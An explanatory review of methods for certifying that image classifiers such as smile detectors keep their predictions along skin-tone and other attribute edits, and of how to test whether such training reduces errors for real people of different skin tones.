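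## Proving that a prediction stays the same along an attribute change

A search can miss misclassified variants of a photograph, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Suppose a smile detector gives the right answer for skin-tone edits of every strength t from −1 to 1, except those between 0.30 and 0.40. A test at nine evenly spaced strengths misses the failure because it tries 0.25 and then 0.50. A gradient search can also miss it by converging to a different local maximum of the loss. Accuracy under perturbation, when measured by a search, is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A more thorough search could lower the 74.55% measured for AdvMix's smile detector.

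A certificate proves that a property holds for every variant in a stated set, including those nobody has generated, which no number of failed attacks can do. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) draws this contrast for a system that transmits image features. Its verifier proved nearly 44% of the properties it checked.

A prediction may stay constant along an attribute change even when the attempt to prove it fails. The share of photographs with a proof is therefore a lower bound on the share whose prediction stays constant. The upper bound is the share for which a search finds no change in the prediction.

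### A line of codes and a shorter representation

LASSI (latent space smoothing for individually fair representations), the method of Peychev and colleagues, certifies that a classifier gives one answer for all the faces along an attribute edit. It uses Glow, the generator with an exact inverse. If E is Glow's encoder and z = E(x) is the code of photograph x, the set is

S(x) = { z + t·a : |t| ≤ ε }

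where a is the attribute direction and ε the largest strength, which is 1 in most of the experiments. This line contains infinitely many faces, yet two vectors and a number describe it completely. The same faces form a complicated curve in pixel space.

An ordinary classifier takes images as input, so a proof would have to cover the generator that turns each point on the line into an image, as well as the classifier. LASSI avoids this by classifying the codes directly. Glow's encoder turns a photograph into a code of 12,288 numbers, a network R reduces the code to a representation of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier C predicts the label from that representation. Because the encoder exactly reverses the generator, the code of an edited face is z + t·a, and the proof only has to cover R and C.

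Training R combines the usual classification loss with a second one:

max over z′ in S(x) of ‖R(z) − R(z′)‖

This is the largest distance between the representation of the photograph and that of any edited version. LASSI estimates it during training by drawing ten random points on the line and using the one whose representation is farthest from the photograph's. AdvMix trains on variants that the classifier gets wrong, whereas LASSI pulls the representations of all variants together, whatever label they receive.

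### Center smoothing and randomized smoothing

Training samples only ten random points along the attribute change, so it can't guarantee a limit on the largest distance. LASSI accounts for the points in between by adding random noise to the input many times and summarising the results. The noisy versions of two nearby inputs largely overlap, which limits how much their summaries can differ.

Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein published in 2021, does this for R:

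1. Draw random strengths t from a normal distribution centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.65, and compute R(z + t·a) for each.
2. Find a ball, as small as possible, that contains at least half of these representations. Its centre, r_cs, becomes the smoothed representation of the photograph.
3. Use further samples to compute a distance d_cs. With at least 99% probability, the smoothed representation of every face on the line lies within d_cs of r_cs.

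Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, does the corresponding job for C. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number in r_cs, classifies 100,000 noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If there are two labels and the winning one has probability p, the answer stays the same within a distance of

d_rs = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

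Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number falls below with probability p. It is 1.28 for p = 0.90 and 1.88 for p = 0.97.

The formula comes from the worst-case classifier consistent with p, which has a flat boundary at this distance. Moving the representation a distance δ straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of the winning label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). With p = 90% and σ = 2.5, LASSI's usual setting on CelebA, a move of 2 lowers this probability to 68.5%, and a move of 3.2 lowers it to 50%, where the predicted label could change. Since p is unknown, the method uses a deliberately low estimate from the samples, which exceeds p at most 0.1% of the time.

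### Comparing the two radii

The certificate holds when d_rs is larger than d_cs, because every face on the line then has a representation inside the region where the answer is constant. Two invented cases, both with σ = 2.5, show how this works:

| | Face A | Face B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the line, d_cs | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Probability of "smiling" under noise | 97% | 90% |
| Safe radius, d_rs | 4.7 | 3.2 |
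| Result | Certified | Not certified |

For face B, an edited version could have a representation 3.5 away from r_cs. At that distance, the proof no longer rules out a different prediction, though the detector might still predict "smiling".

The error probabilities of the two smoothing steps add up to 1.1%, so a certificate holds with at least 98.9% probability. Peychev and colleagues tested this by classifying the two ends of each line. Across 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and random seed, each with 312 photographs, they found eight certified photographs whose classification changed at an end of the line. So false certificates occur, though in this check they found far fewer than the 1.1% allowed.

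The proof applies to the smoothed detector, which has to draw samples every time it classifies a photograph. Evaluating one photograph took up to six seconds, so the test used only 312 photographs.

### Results for skin tone and combined attributes

LASSI handles several attributes at once by adding a multiple of each direction to the code and limiting the combined size of the multiples to ε. The table gives results for smile detection, averaged over five runs. The "random edits" baseline trains on ten random variants of each photograph, without the loss that pulls their representations together.

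| Edit | Ordinary: accuracy / certified | Random edits: accuracy / certified | LASSI: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3% / 0.6% | 85.7% / 12.2% | 85.9% / 98.0% |
| Pale skin and youth | 86.0% / 0.4% | 85.8% / 9.9% | 85.8% / 97.3% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 86.2% / 0.0% | 86.4% / 3.6% | 85.5% / 86.5% |

The gap in certified shares may overstate how differently the detectors behave. When the same researchers compared only the ends of the pale-skin line with the original photograph, the answer stayed the same for 78.4% of photographs with ordinary training, 90.1% with random edits and 99.6% with LASSI. The share of photographs whose answer stays the same along the whole line is therefore between 0.6% and 78.4% for ordinary training and between 98.0% and 99.6% for LASSI. LASSI's advantage is at least about 20 percentage points over ordinary training and 8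 over random edits, but it could be much larger.

The baselines' wide spread explains why so few of their proofs succeed. On validation photographs, the ordinary model's d_cs averaged 33.4 for pale skin. With its σ of 10, a safe radius that large requires the classifier to give the same label to about 99.96% of the noisy copies.

All three detectors in the table work from Glow's codes and use smoothing, so the table also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by doing so. A standard ResNet-18 given the photographs directly scored 90.9% on the same test, five points more than LASSI. In detecting earrings, the ResNet scored 88.2%. LASSI trained against pale-skin edits scored 85.0% and certified 98.5% of photographs. Always giving the more common answer would score 78.2%.

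A certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same, so a certified prediction can be wrong. Since 98.0% of faces were certified and 14.1% were misclassified, at least 12.1% were both. The certified share is therefore not comparable with AdvMix's accuracy under perturbation, which counts only correct answers.

The abstract says that LASSI increases certified individual fairness "by up to 90%". This means that the share of photographs certified rises by up to 90 percentage points, not that errors or bias fall by 90%. The paper does not identify the experiment behind the figure, but the closest match is on FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. In that experiment, the edit followed a direction computed from the label "Black", and the task was to assign each face to one of three age groups. The certified share was 90.8% with LASSI and 0.6% with random edits, while accuracy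 was 65.1% and 67.1% respectively.

LASSI's advantage over random edits shrinks with other attribute directions. When the pale-skin direction was the normal of a linear classifier, 90.3% of photographs could be certified with random edits and 98.8% with LASSI. Larger pictures were harder to certify. At 128 by 128 pixels, with the original direction and settings, LASSI certified 70.6% for pale skin, with a standard deviation of 14.2 percentage points between runs.

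LASSI can also train a representation before anyone has chosen the task. In one experiment, R was trained without labels to preserve the information in the code. Separate classifiers then used R for seven tasks, including detecting smiles, lipstick and wavy hair. Depending on the task, 91.2% to 94.0% of photographs had a certificate for the pale-skin edit.

### Following the line through existing networks

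*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) uses an ordinary image classifier, so its proof has to cover the generator as well. The networks alternate between linear steps and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear step keeps a straight line segment straight, while ReLU bends it wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero. For example, the first coordinate of the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, 3) crosses zero at (0, 2), so after ReLU the segment runs from (0, 1) to (0, 2) and then to (1, 3).

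Tracking every bend gives the exact outputs for all faces on the line, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In their experiments, exact tracking frequently used up the graphics processor's 12 GB of memory. Their method, ApproxLine, replaces groups of short segments with boxes that record the lowest and highest value of each number. A box contains everything it replaces, so anything proved for the whole box also holds for those segments. But the box also contains values that no face on the line produces, which can make a true statement impossible to prove.

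Simpler methods, which enclose the whole path in one convex shape, failed to prove that any prediction stays the same. A convex shape that contains two pictures also contains their average. For a turning head, the average of a face looking left and the same face looking right is a meaningless overlay of the two.

ApproxLine can prove that an attribute detector's answer holds along the whole line, or bound the fraction of the line on which it holds. For one face, Mirman and colleagues added a moustache and proved that the detector's answers for 30 of 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed constant. The answer for "no beard" held on at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of the line. These bounds do not depend on random samples, so they avoid the 1.1% chance of error that comes with sampling.

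This kind of proof limits how large the networks can be. The generator had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676, for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator was also part of an autoencoder without an exact inverse, so the line starts from a reconstruction of the photograph, and the proof does not cover the original.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), the published version of this work, calls the verifier GenProve. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su) uses the same idea in its method, GCert, which treats many kinds of image change as directions in a generator's latent space.

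### Smoothing over a learned set

A line allows only the kind of change that lies in its direction, but Wong and Kolter certify a whole ball of codes in the sets they learned from matched pairs. They add random noise to the code, generate the altered pictures, and apply randomized smoothing to the classifier's answers. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, they chose radii that contain the codes of a quarter, half and three quarters of the corrupted photographs. The accuracies were:

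| Noise level | Ordinary corrupted photographs | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

(The 86.7% is identical to that classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs. It would mean that every correct answer had a certificate at this radius, so it may be a copying error.)

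On ordinary corrupted photographs, classifiers using the two lower noise levels were more accurate than the worst-case-trained classifier, which scored 90.3%. But no classifier had any certified accuracy at radius 10.2, where the worst-case-trained classifier kept 55.6% accuracy against a search. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise needed for such a large radius produces codes well outside the range of most real corruptions. LASSI's center smoothing avoids this problem because its noise varies only the strength of the edit.

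The lighting results were weaker. At a radius that included half of the lighting changes, the certificate covered 12.4% of pixels. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes, compared with 41.7% after worst-case training.

### Certificates from 2026

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certify predictions against changes to combinations of attributes that are either present or absent. They add a layer to a generator to record named attributes, such as 15 visible features of birds. To smooth the classifier, they switch each attribute with a fixed probability and classify the generated pictures. The certificate gives a number of attributes that can be switched, in any combination, without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction.

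With 15 attributes, a certificate for up to two switches covers 121 versions of a bird: the original, 15 with one attribute switched and 105 with two. That is few enough to generate and classify every one. Peychev and colleagues recommend this approach for attributes such as eyeglasses, where intermediate values make no sense. Skin tone has intermediate values, so switching it on or off would leave most tones unchecked. Zhang and colleagues also certify continuous changes to the latent code, but they evaluate only generated pictures and claim no universal guarantee.

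Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, need no image generator. A vision-language model of this kind converts pictures and descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and chooses the label whose description has the embedding most similar to the picture's. To represent an attribute change, they take the embeddings of two descriptions, one with the attribute and one without. They rotate the part of the picture's embedding that lies in the plane of those two and leave the rest unchanged. The difference between the scores of two labels then has the form

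A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where φ is the angle of rotation. Solving for zero gives the exact point at which the lead changes. With invented values of A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0.01, "smiling" leads "not smiling" from 0° up to 48.4°. In one of their examples, a picture of gyoza kept its label as the attribute "triangular" increased to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, then became "samosa".

Unlike generator-based methods, the calculation needs no random samples and no training pictures for each new attribute. But the proof is about points in the embedding space, and a given point may not be the embedding of any photograph. As with text-guided editing, a description of dark skin may also bring in unrelated associations.

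Neither method uses a diffusion model. Combining one with smoothing would be slow, because the model would have to edit the photograph again for every sample. If each edit took one second, the 10,000 samples that Wong and Kolter use would take almost three hours per photograph.

### What lies outside the proof

Every LASSI certificate depends on the generator, the direction a and the limit ε. A smaller ε, which shortens the line, or a direction that barely changes skin tone makes certification easier. Certified shares are therefore comparable only between edits that change skin tone by similar amounts.

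The line also has only one dimension in a space of 12,288, so a second photograph of the same person, taken a moment later, would almost certainly not lie on it. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their set may omit faces that a person would consider similar, and that certificates may not always hold in the real world.

The set can also include faces that it should not. If an edit removes a smile, a smile detector that correctly changes its answer will fail certification, while one whose answer stays the same can pass. A high certified share then partly measures excessive invariance, as it did for the provably robust digit classifier.

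Peychev and colleagues also checked their certificates on 3D Shapes, which has true pictures of each object at 15 orientations. The task was to name an object's colour whatever its orientation. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test objects. Its answer varied between the true pictures for 0.3% of the 300, about one object, and that object had no certificate at any orientation. This is consistent with the proof, but one failure is too few to test the certificates well.

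*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about its own method of certifying classifiers with generators. The formal description is only as good as the generator's match to real variation, and the method can only verify classifiers smaller than a ResNet. The paper recommends having people check the generated changes and any counterexamples during verification.

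## Whether errors fall for real people of different skin tones

Searches and certificates both describe how a classifier handles edited pictures. People who use a smile detector care more about whether it makes fewer mistakes on real photographs of people with their skin tone. Measuring that requires a test set sorted by skin tone, and the sorting introduces errors.

### Measuring skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale, long the standard in dermatology, sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. As Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, the first version had only four types and relied on a person's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. The two darkest types came later, and critics say the scale still favours lighter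 skin.

The Monk scale, developed by Harvard researcher Ellis Monk, describes how skin looks rather than how easily it burns. It has ten tones, shown as colour samples, and an annotator picks the one closest to the skin of the person in a photograph.

The individual typology angle, or ITA, needs no annotator because it comes from the pixels:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the skin's lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is its position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin, and Thong and colleagues give 28° as the usual border between light and dark types. A face with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°. If dimmer light lowers L* to 57 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle falls to 25°, and the same person moves from the light group to the dark one.

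The formula also leaves out a*, the position between green and red, so it can give a flushed face and a pale one the same angle. This omission matters for smile detectors because redness affected the commercial ones more than lightness did. Thong and colleagues therefore measure lightness and hue separately, using arctan(b*/a*) for hue.

ITA seems least reliable for people with darker skin, who are the main concern in a fairness test. *TrustSkin* (2025) reports that ITA often misclassifies medium and dark skin, and *DermDiff* (2025) found that on photographs of skin disease it worked well only for lighter tones. The result also depends on which pixels are used to calculate it. *True to Tone?* (2026) extracted the skin colour of each face in four ways and took a majority vote, because the four methods could put the same person in different classes.

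### How far annotators agree

Human annotators also disagree about skin tone, but usually only slightly. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one expert labeled 3,564 people on the Monk scale, and two more annotators labeled 1,000 of them, 100 from each tone. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between people with the disagreement about each person, was 0.939 out of 1. It is this high partly because the sample was spread evenly over all ten tones, so a disagreement of one tone is small compared with the full range.

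Schumann and colleagues tested the effect of lighting with 1,515 pictures of 19 people, taken in good and poor light. Five trained annotators in each of five countries rated every picture. For all but one of the 19 people, the median rating was within one tone of the rating that Monk had approved. The average distance from the approved rating was 0.78 tones in both kinds of light, so trained people can apparently allow for lighting that would mislead a pixel formula.

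Annotators can't always judge a person's skin tone correctly from a picture. Matias and colleagues warn that someone with the darkest Monk tone may look like tone 3 under intense light. Ratings also vary with where the annotators live. In a smaller study by Schumann and colleagues, professional photographers in India tended to give one person tones 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States gave the same person tones 5 to 7. The researchers recommend ten ratings for a difficult picture, two from each of five regions. Annotators also need to see the face, since *Skin Deep* (2023) found less agreement on isolated patches of skin.

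Random errors in skin-tone labels make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a detector is wrong on 5% of light-skinned faces and 15% of dark-skinned ones, the groups are the same size, and one in five skin-tone labels is wrong in each group. The measured error rates will be 7% and 13%, so a ten-point gap appears as six points. Lighting can make the gap look larger. If dim photographs are harder to classify and also tend to end up in the dark-skinned group, that group will have more errors even when skin tone has no effect.

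### Audits with edited faces

Editing one face avoids this confusion between groups, provided the edit changes nothing else. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, audited a smile classifier trained on CelebA. They generated faces with a GAN, moved each along an attribute direction d, and measured the average change in the smile score f:

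S = E[ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

The classifier reacted to changes in age, make-up, hair colour and facial hair. Denton and colleagues attribute no effect to skin tone. To keep the directions that change each attribute from also changing smiles, they used the same proportion of smiling faces with the attribute as without it. They checked by eye that the mouths stayed the same, and left a test with many human viewers for later. Adding make-up sometimes changed hair length or removed a beard, so part of the apparent make-up effect may come from those changes.

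Their results on real photographs also suggest that make-up contributes to errors. Among people who were not smiling, the classifier wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of those with heavy make-up and 12.3% of the others.

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, edited race and gender in photographs of people at work. They made more than 300,000 edited pictures from 64,500 originals and sent them to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. They measured how steeply the frequency of a label such as "nurse" rose or fell as the edit grew stronger. The services were generally less sensitive to race than to gender.

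To limit unwanted changes, Joo and Kärkkäinen held attributes such as smiling and age fixed and pasted only the edited facial skin back into the photograph. This leaves the hair and background unchanged, but a hand in the picture also keeps its old colour. The race edit may alter facial features as well as skin colour, so the study gives no separate figure for skin tone.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) had the most thorough controls. The researchers used StyleGAN2 to generate 1,000 sets of eight faces, each set showing a face with light and dark skin, shorter and longer hair, and a male and female appearance. Five people rated every picture on each attribute and on how fake it looked. The researchers used these ratings in their analysis instead of the values the generator was supposed to produce. After removing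 unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, they tested two gender classifiers on the remaining 5,335 pictures.

Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all affected the error rate, but skin tone had a negligible effect. Yet on real portraits of members of parliament, the same classifiers did worst on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that hair length explains the difference, because the dark-skinned women in those portraits more often had short hair.

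The ratings also revealed faults in the edits. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which a classifier could use to recognise him as male. Editing an image of a dark-skinned man to show a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which the researchers noticed only after the rating was finished. The earrings could have made those women easier to classify and hidden an increase in errors due to dark skin.

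### Does skin tone itself cause the gap?

Two years earlier, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion without a generator in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They changed only the brightness of the skin in real portraits of parliamentarians. Before the edits, IBM's gender classifier had correctly classified 98.5% of the light-skinned women but only 82.5% of the dark-skinned women. Lightening the skin corrected the answer for 5 of 212 dark-skinned women with one editing method and 9 with another. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women produced at most 2 new errors.

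Muthukumar and colleagues call the effect of skin tone minimal, but the classifier had already classified most of the 212 women correctly. An accuracy of 82.5% implies about 37 errors, and the second method corrected roughly a quarter of them. That would have closed about 4 points of the 16-point gap between the two groups. Of the four confidence intervals for the average change in score, only the one for this method on dark-skinned women excludes zero. Skin tone may therefore explain some, but less than half, of the gap.

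Hair is unlikely to explain the whole gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. Among women with short hair, the classifier recognised 75% of those with dark skin and 90% of those with light skin. Among women with long hair, it recognised 92% and 99.5%. When Muthukumar and colleagues cropped out the hair and used other classifiers, one was right about 66% of dark-skinned women and 80% of light-skinned women. They suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, together with make-up, contribute to the gap.

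Thong and colleagues' later edits give skin tone a larger role than either study does. Besides the smile detectors, they tested four gender classifiers on 30,000 portraits. The table compares the error rates for unedited reconstructions with those after darkening:

| Classifier | Women, before | Women, darker | Men, before | Men, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0.33% | 1.16% | 5.18% | 2.27% |
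| Azure | 0.22% | 0.89% | 4.20% | 2.28% |
| Clarifai | 4.69% | 6.96% | 14.06% | 7.80% |
| FairFace model | 0.51% | 1.79% | 7.09% | 3.43% |

Darker skin shifted all four classifiers' predictions towards "male", which raised errors on women and lowered them on men. An analysis that combines both sexes, like the main regression of Balakrishnan and colleagues, could miss this because the two effects partly cancel. But this cancellation can't be the full explanation, since they also saw no consistent effect of skin tone within groups of the same sex and hair length. The studies used different classifiers, and Thong and colleagues' edits may have changed features besides skin tone.

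Even in this table, darkening added only 0.7 to 2.3 points to the error rates for women, far less than the 16-point gap for IBM's classifier. Training a classifier to ignore skin-tone edits can remove only the part of a gap that skin tone causes. If most of the gap comes from make-up, hair or facial structure, errors for real people may fall only slightly.

### Group accuracy after training on generated images

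The most direct evidence comes from medicine, because several studies there add generated images to the training data and test on real patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) did this for tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin conditions. It found that the added images made results fairer on test images that differed from the training images. It used the generated images as additional training examples and did not search for the worst variant.

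Later dermatology studies often test on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 pictures divided into light, medium and dark skin (*Class-N-Diff*, 2025). In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), a classifier trained only on generated images classified malignancy correctly in 86.4% of held-out real pictures. Further training on real images raised this to 90.9%, and EOM, a fairness score where higher is better, rose from 69.6 to 86.6.

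This result is encouraging for random augmentation, but the sample is small. If a test used a fifth of DDI, for example, each skin-tone group would have about 44 pictures, and one picture would change a group's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. A fairness score can also rise because accuracy falls for the best group, so it should be reported with each group's accuracy.

DermDiff went further in balancing its training data, generating 60,000 skin images, with 10,000 benign and 10,000 malignant for each of three tones. It evaluated diagnosis separately by tone on DDI. It also trained a network to recognise skin tone. On darker skin, this network did better when trained on real and generated images together than on either alone. DermDiff likewise sampled its images rather than searching for the hardest ones.

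*CAMEO* (2026) comes closer to a skin-tone edit. It finds the diseased area in a picture and replaces the surrounding skin with skin of another tone. The swaps did not improve ordinary accuracy on 342 test pictures, where a baseline trained on balanced data did best, at 84.8%. They did help under a small pixel attack, where one version of CAMEO was 27.2% accurate and the baseline 8.5%. CAMEO uses the swaps to augment the training data and does not search for the worst case. The swaps also leave the diseased area unchanged, which is risky for conditions that look different on dark skin.

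In face recognition, better accuracy has not reliably brought smaller gaps. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) trained on artificially degraded photographs and tested on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), which contains African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. It compared how often the system accepted two different people as the same person:

r = false match rate of the group / geometric mean of the four groups' rates

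If four groups had error rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.4%, the geometric mean would be 0.2% and the groups' ratios to it would be 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. Halving every rate would improve the system for everyone but leave the ratios unchanged. In the actual results, the African group had the highest ratio throughout, and the Caucasian group's ratio stayed far below 1. The two most accurate models did not consistently reduce inequality, and one of them had the largest group ratio. The training did not use skin-tone edits or worst-case search.

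Training only on synthetic faces can increase errors. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) compared published results on RFW and found that most recognisers trained on synthetic faces did worse for every ethnic group than those trained on real faces. They typically did worst on African faces, whereas recognisers trained on real faces did worst on Asian ones. However, training on one synthetic dataset, VariFace, gave better results than training on a standard real one. These comparisons cover ordinary training on generated faces, not training to ignore attribute changes.

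We found no study that trains a classifier on worst-case skin-tone edits and reports its accuracy on real photographs for each skin tone, though one may exist. AdvMix improved clean accuracy, but that gain is not broken down by skin tone. Shapira and colleagues trained against worst-case edits of real faces, but the edits combined age, lighting and facial shape. The evidence that training with generated images can help particular groups therefore comes from random augmentation.

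### When the generator has seen few dark-skinned faces

A generator can only produce variants that it has learned to produce, and most face generators were trained on unbalanced collections. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) had crowd workers label 1,000 random pictures from FFHQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN. They judged 69% of the people to be white and 4% to be Black. Thong and colleagues measured skin lightness instead and classed 33.7% of the skin in FFHQ as dark. This is compatible with the 4% figure, since the 33.7% also includes many people of other races and anyone photographed in poor light.

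Some generators make the imbalance worse. In *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020), non-white faces made up 24% of the training data but only 11.33% of one GAN's output and 1.33% of an older design's. The generated non-white faces were also of lower quality. StyleGAN3 did better in Thong and colleagues' test, where 33.5% of its faces had dark skin, almost the same share as in its training data. Truncation, a common setting that keeps latent codes close to the average to avoid strange pictures, can still worsen the imbalance. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* found that stronger truncation raised the share of white faces.

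A GAN's discriminator can add its own bias. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that StyleGAN3's discriminator systematically gave lower scores to faces of certain races, and that imbalance in the training data did not fully explain this. Since a generator learns from these scores, it may receive less reward for realistic faces of those races.

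In worst-case training, the rarity of dark-skinned faces is easier to overcome than a generator's inability to produce realistic ones. Gradient steps may reach dark skin even from a light-skinned starting point, but no search can find a realistic face that the generator cannot produce. If the generator's dark-skinned variants have blurred features or odd textures, the classifier will learn to cope with those faults, which may not help it with real skin.

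Newer editors that follow written instructions have a related fault. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that they lightened the skin in 72–75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% of portraits of white people. The apparent race changed in 14% of the Indian portraits and 1% of the white ones. At these rates, if a developer used such an editor to vary the background in 1,000 photographs of Black people, more than 700 of the copies would show lighter skin than the originals, and the training set would contain fewer dark-skinned faces than its labels indicate.

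*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no skin-tone bias in whether most editing models made the requested change. But in one of its two image collections, every model made the most unrequested changes to dark-skinned men. An editor that follows instructions equally well for everyone can therefore still spoil more training pictures for one group.

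### A sound test on real people

A better test would use real photographs of people who are not in the training data of either the classifier or the generator. Matias and colleagues split their collection by person because a network can otherwise do well by memorising faces or backgrounds. Each person should appear both smiling and not smiling, in the same range of lighting, so that the groups differ as little as possible besides skin tone.

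Schumann and colleagues' collection already has much of this structure. It shows each person with several expressions and in several kinds of light, and its terms allow evaluation but not training. But it includes only 19 people, about two per Monk tone, and even eighty pictures of each person can't make up for having so few people. If a detector misclassifies 15% of a group, testing it on 100 people from that group gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which falls to about 2.2 points with 1,000 people.

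*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) proposes auditing classifiers with generated images because real collections lack many combinations of age, sex and skin type. Such images are useful for finding possible faults, but a test of whether training with a generator reduces errors can't use images from the same generator in place of the missing people.

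The skin-tone labels for the test photographs should also be independent of the system used to make the edits. If one tone classifier both guides the edits and sorts the test photographs, its mistakes will affect the training and the test in the same way. Collecting ten human ratings per person, from raters in several regions and based on several pictures, would avoid this. Measuring the skin with a colour instrument would be a useful check, though it describes the skin itself and not how it appears in a photograph.

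The comparison needs at least four versions of the same classifier: one trained on ordinary data, one with random edits, one with worst-case edits, and one with additional real photographs of underrepresented people, which are the obvious alternative to a generator. The two kinds of edit should use the same amount of computation, and each version needs several training runs.

Results should list missed smiles and false smile detections separately for each skin tone. When Thong and colleagues darkened faces, AWS's overall accuracy fell only from 93.26% to 92.63%, but its accuracy on smiling faces fell four points. Overall figures are even less informative when one group dominates the test data. *SynthFaces* (2026) estimates that white people make up 63% to 88% of the pairs in five standard face-recognition benchmarks.

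Testing the classifier on images from a second generator would show whether it has learned to ignore skin tone or only the way the first generator renders it. The second generator should differ in its training photographs as well as its design. Thong and colleagues found that a GAN and a diffusion model trained on FFHQ both reproduced its shortage of dark, yellowish skin, so agreement between those two would be weak evidence that the classifier ignores skin tone.

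People should also inspect the edits from both generators. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used annotators to verify a set of synthetic faces before testing recognition systems on it. For a smile detector, the raters should judge expression, skin tone and identity without seeing the original label. They need to see both random edits and those the worst-case search selected. Such ratings are affordable, since Balakrishnan and colleagues collected about 520,000 in roughly ten hours at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,240 in total.

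Worst-case training would pass if it reduced errors on real dark-skinned faces by more than random edits did, without raising them for anyone else. If it instead raised accuracy on both generators' edits but left the errors on real faces unchanged, the remaining errors would probably come from something the edits do not change, such as make-up, facial structure or how people smile in the photographs.
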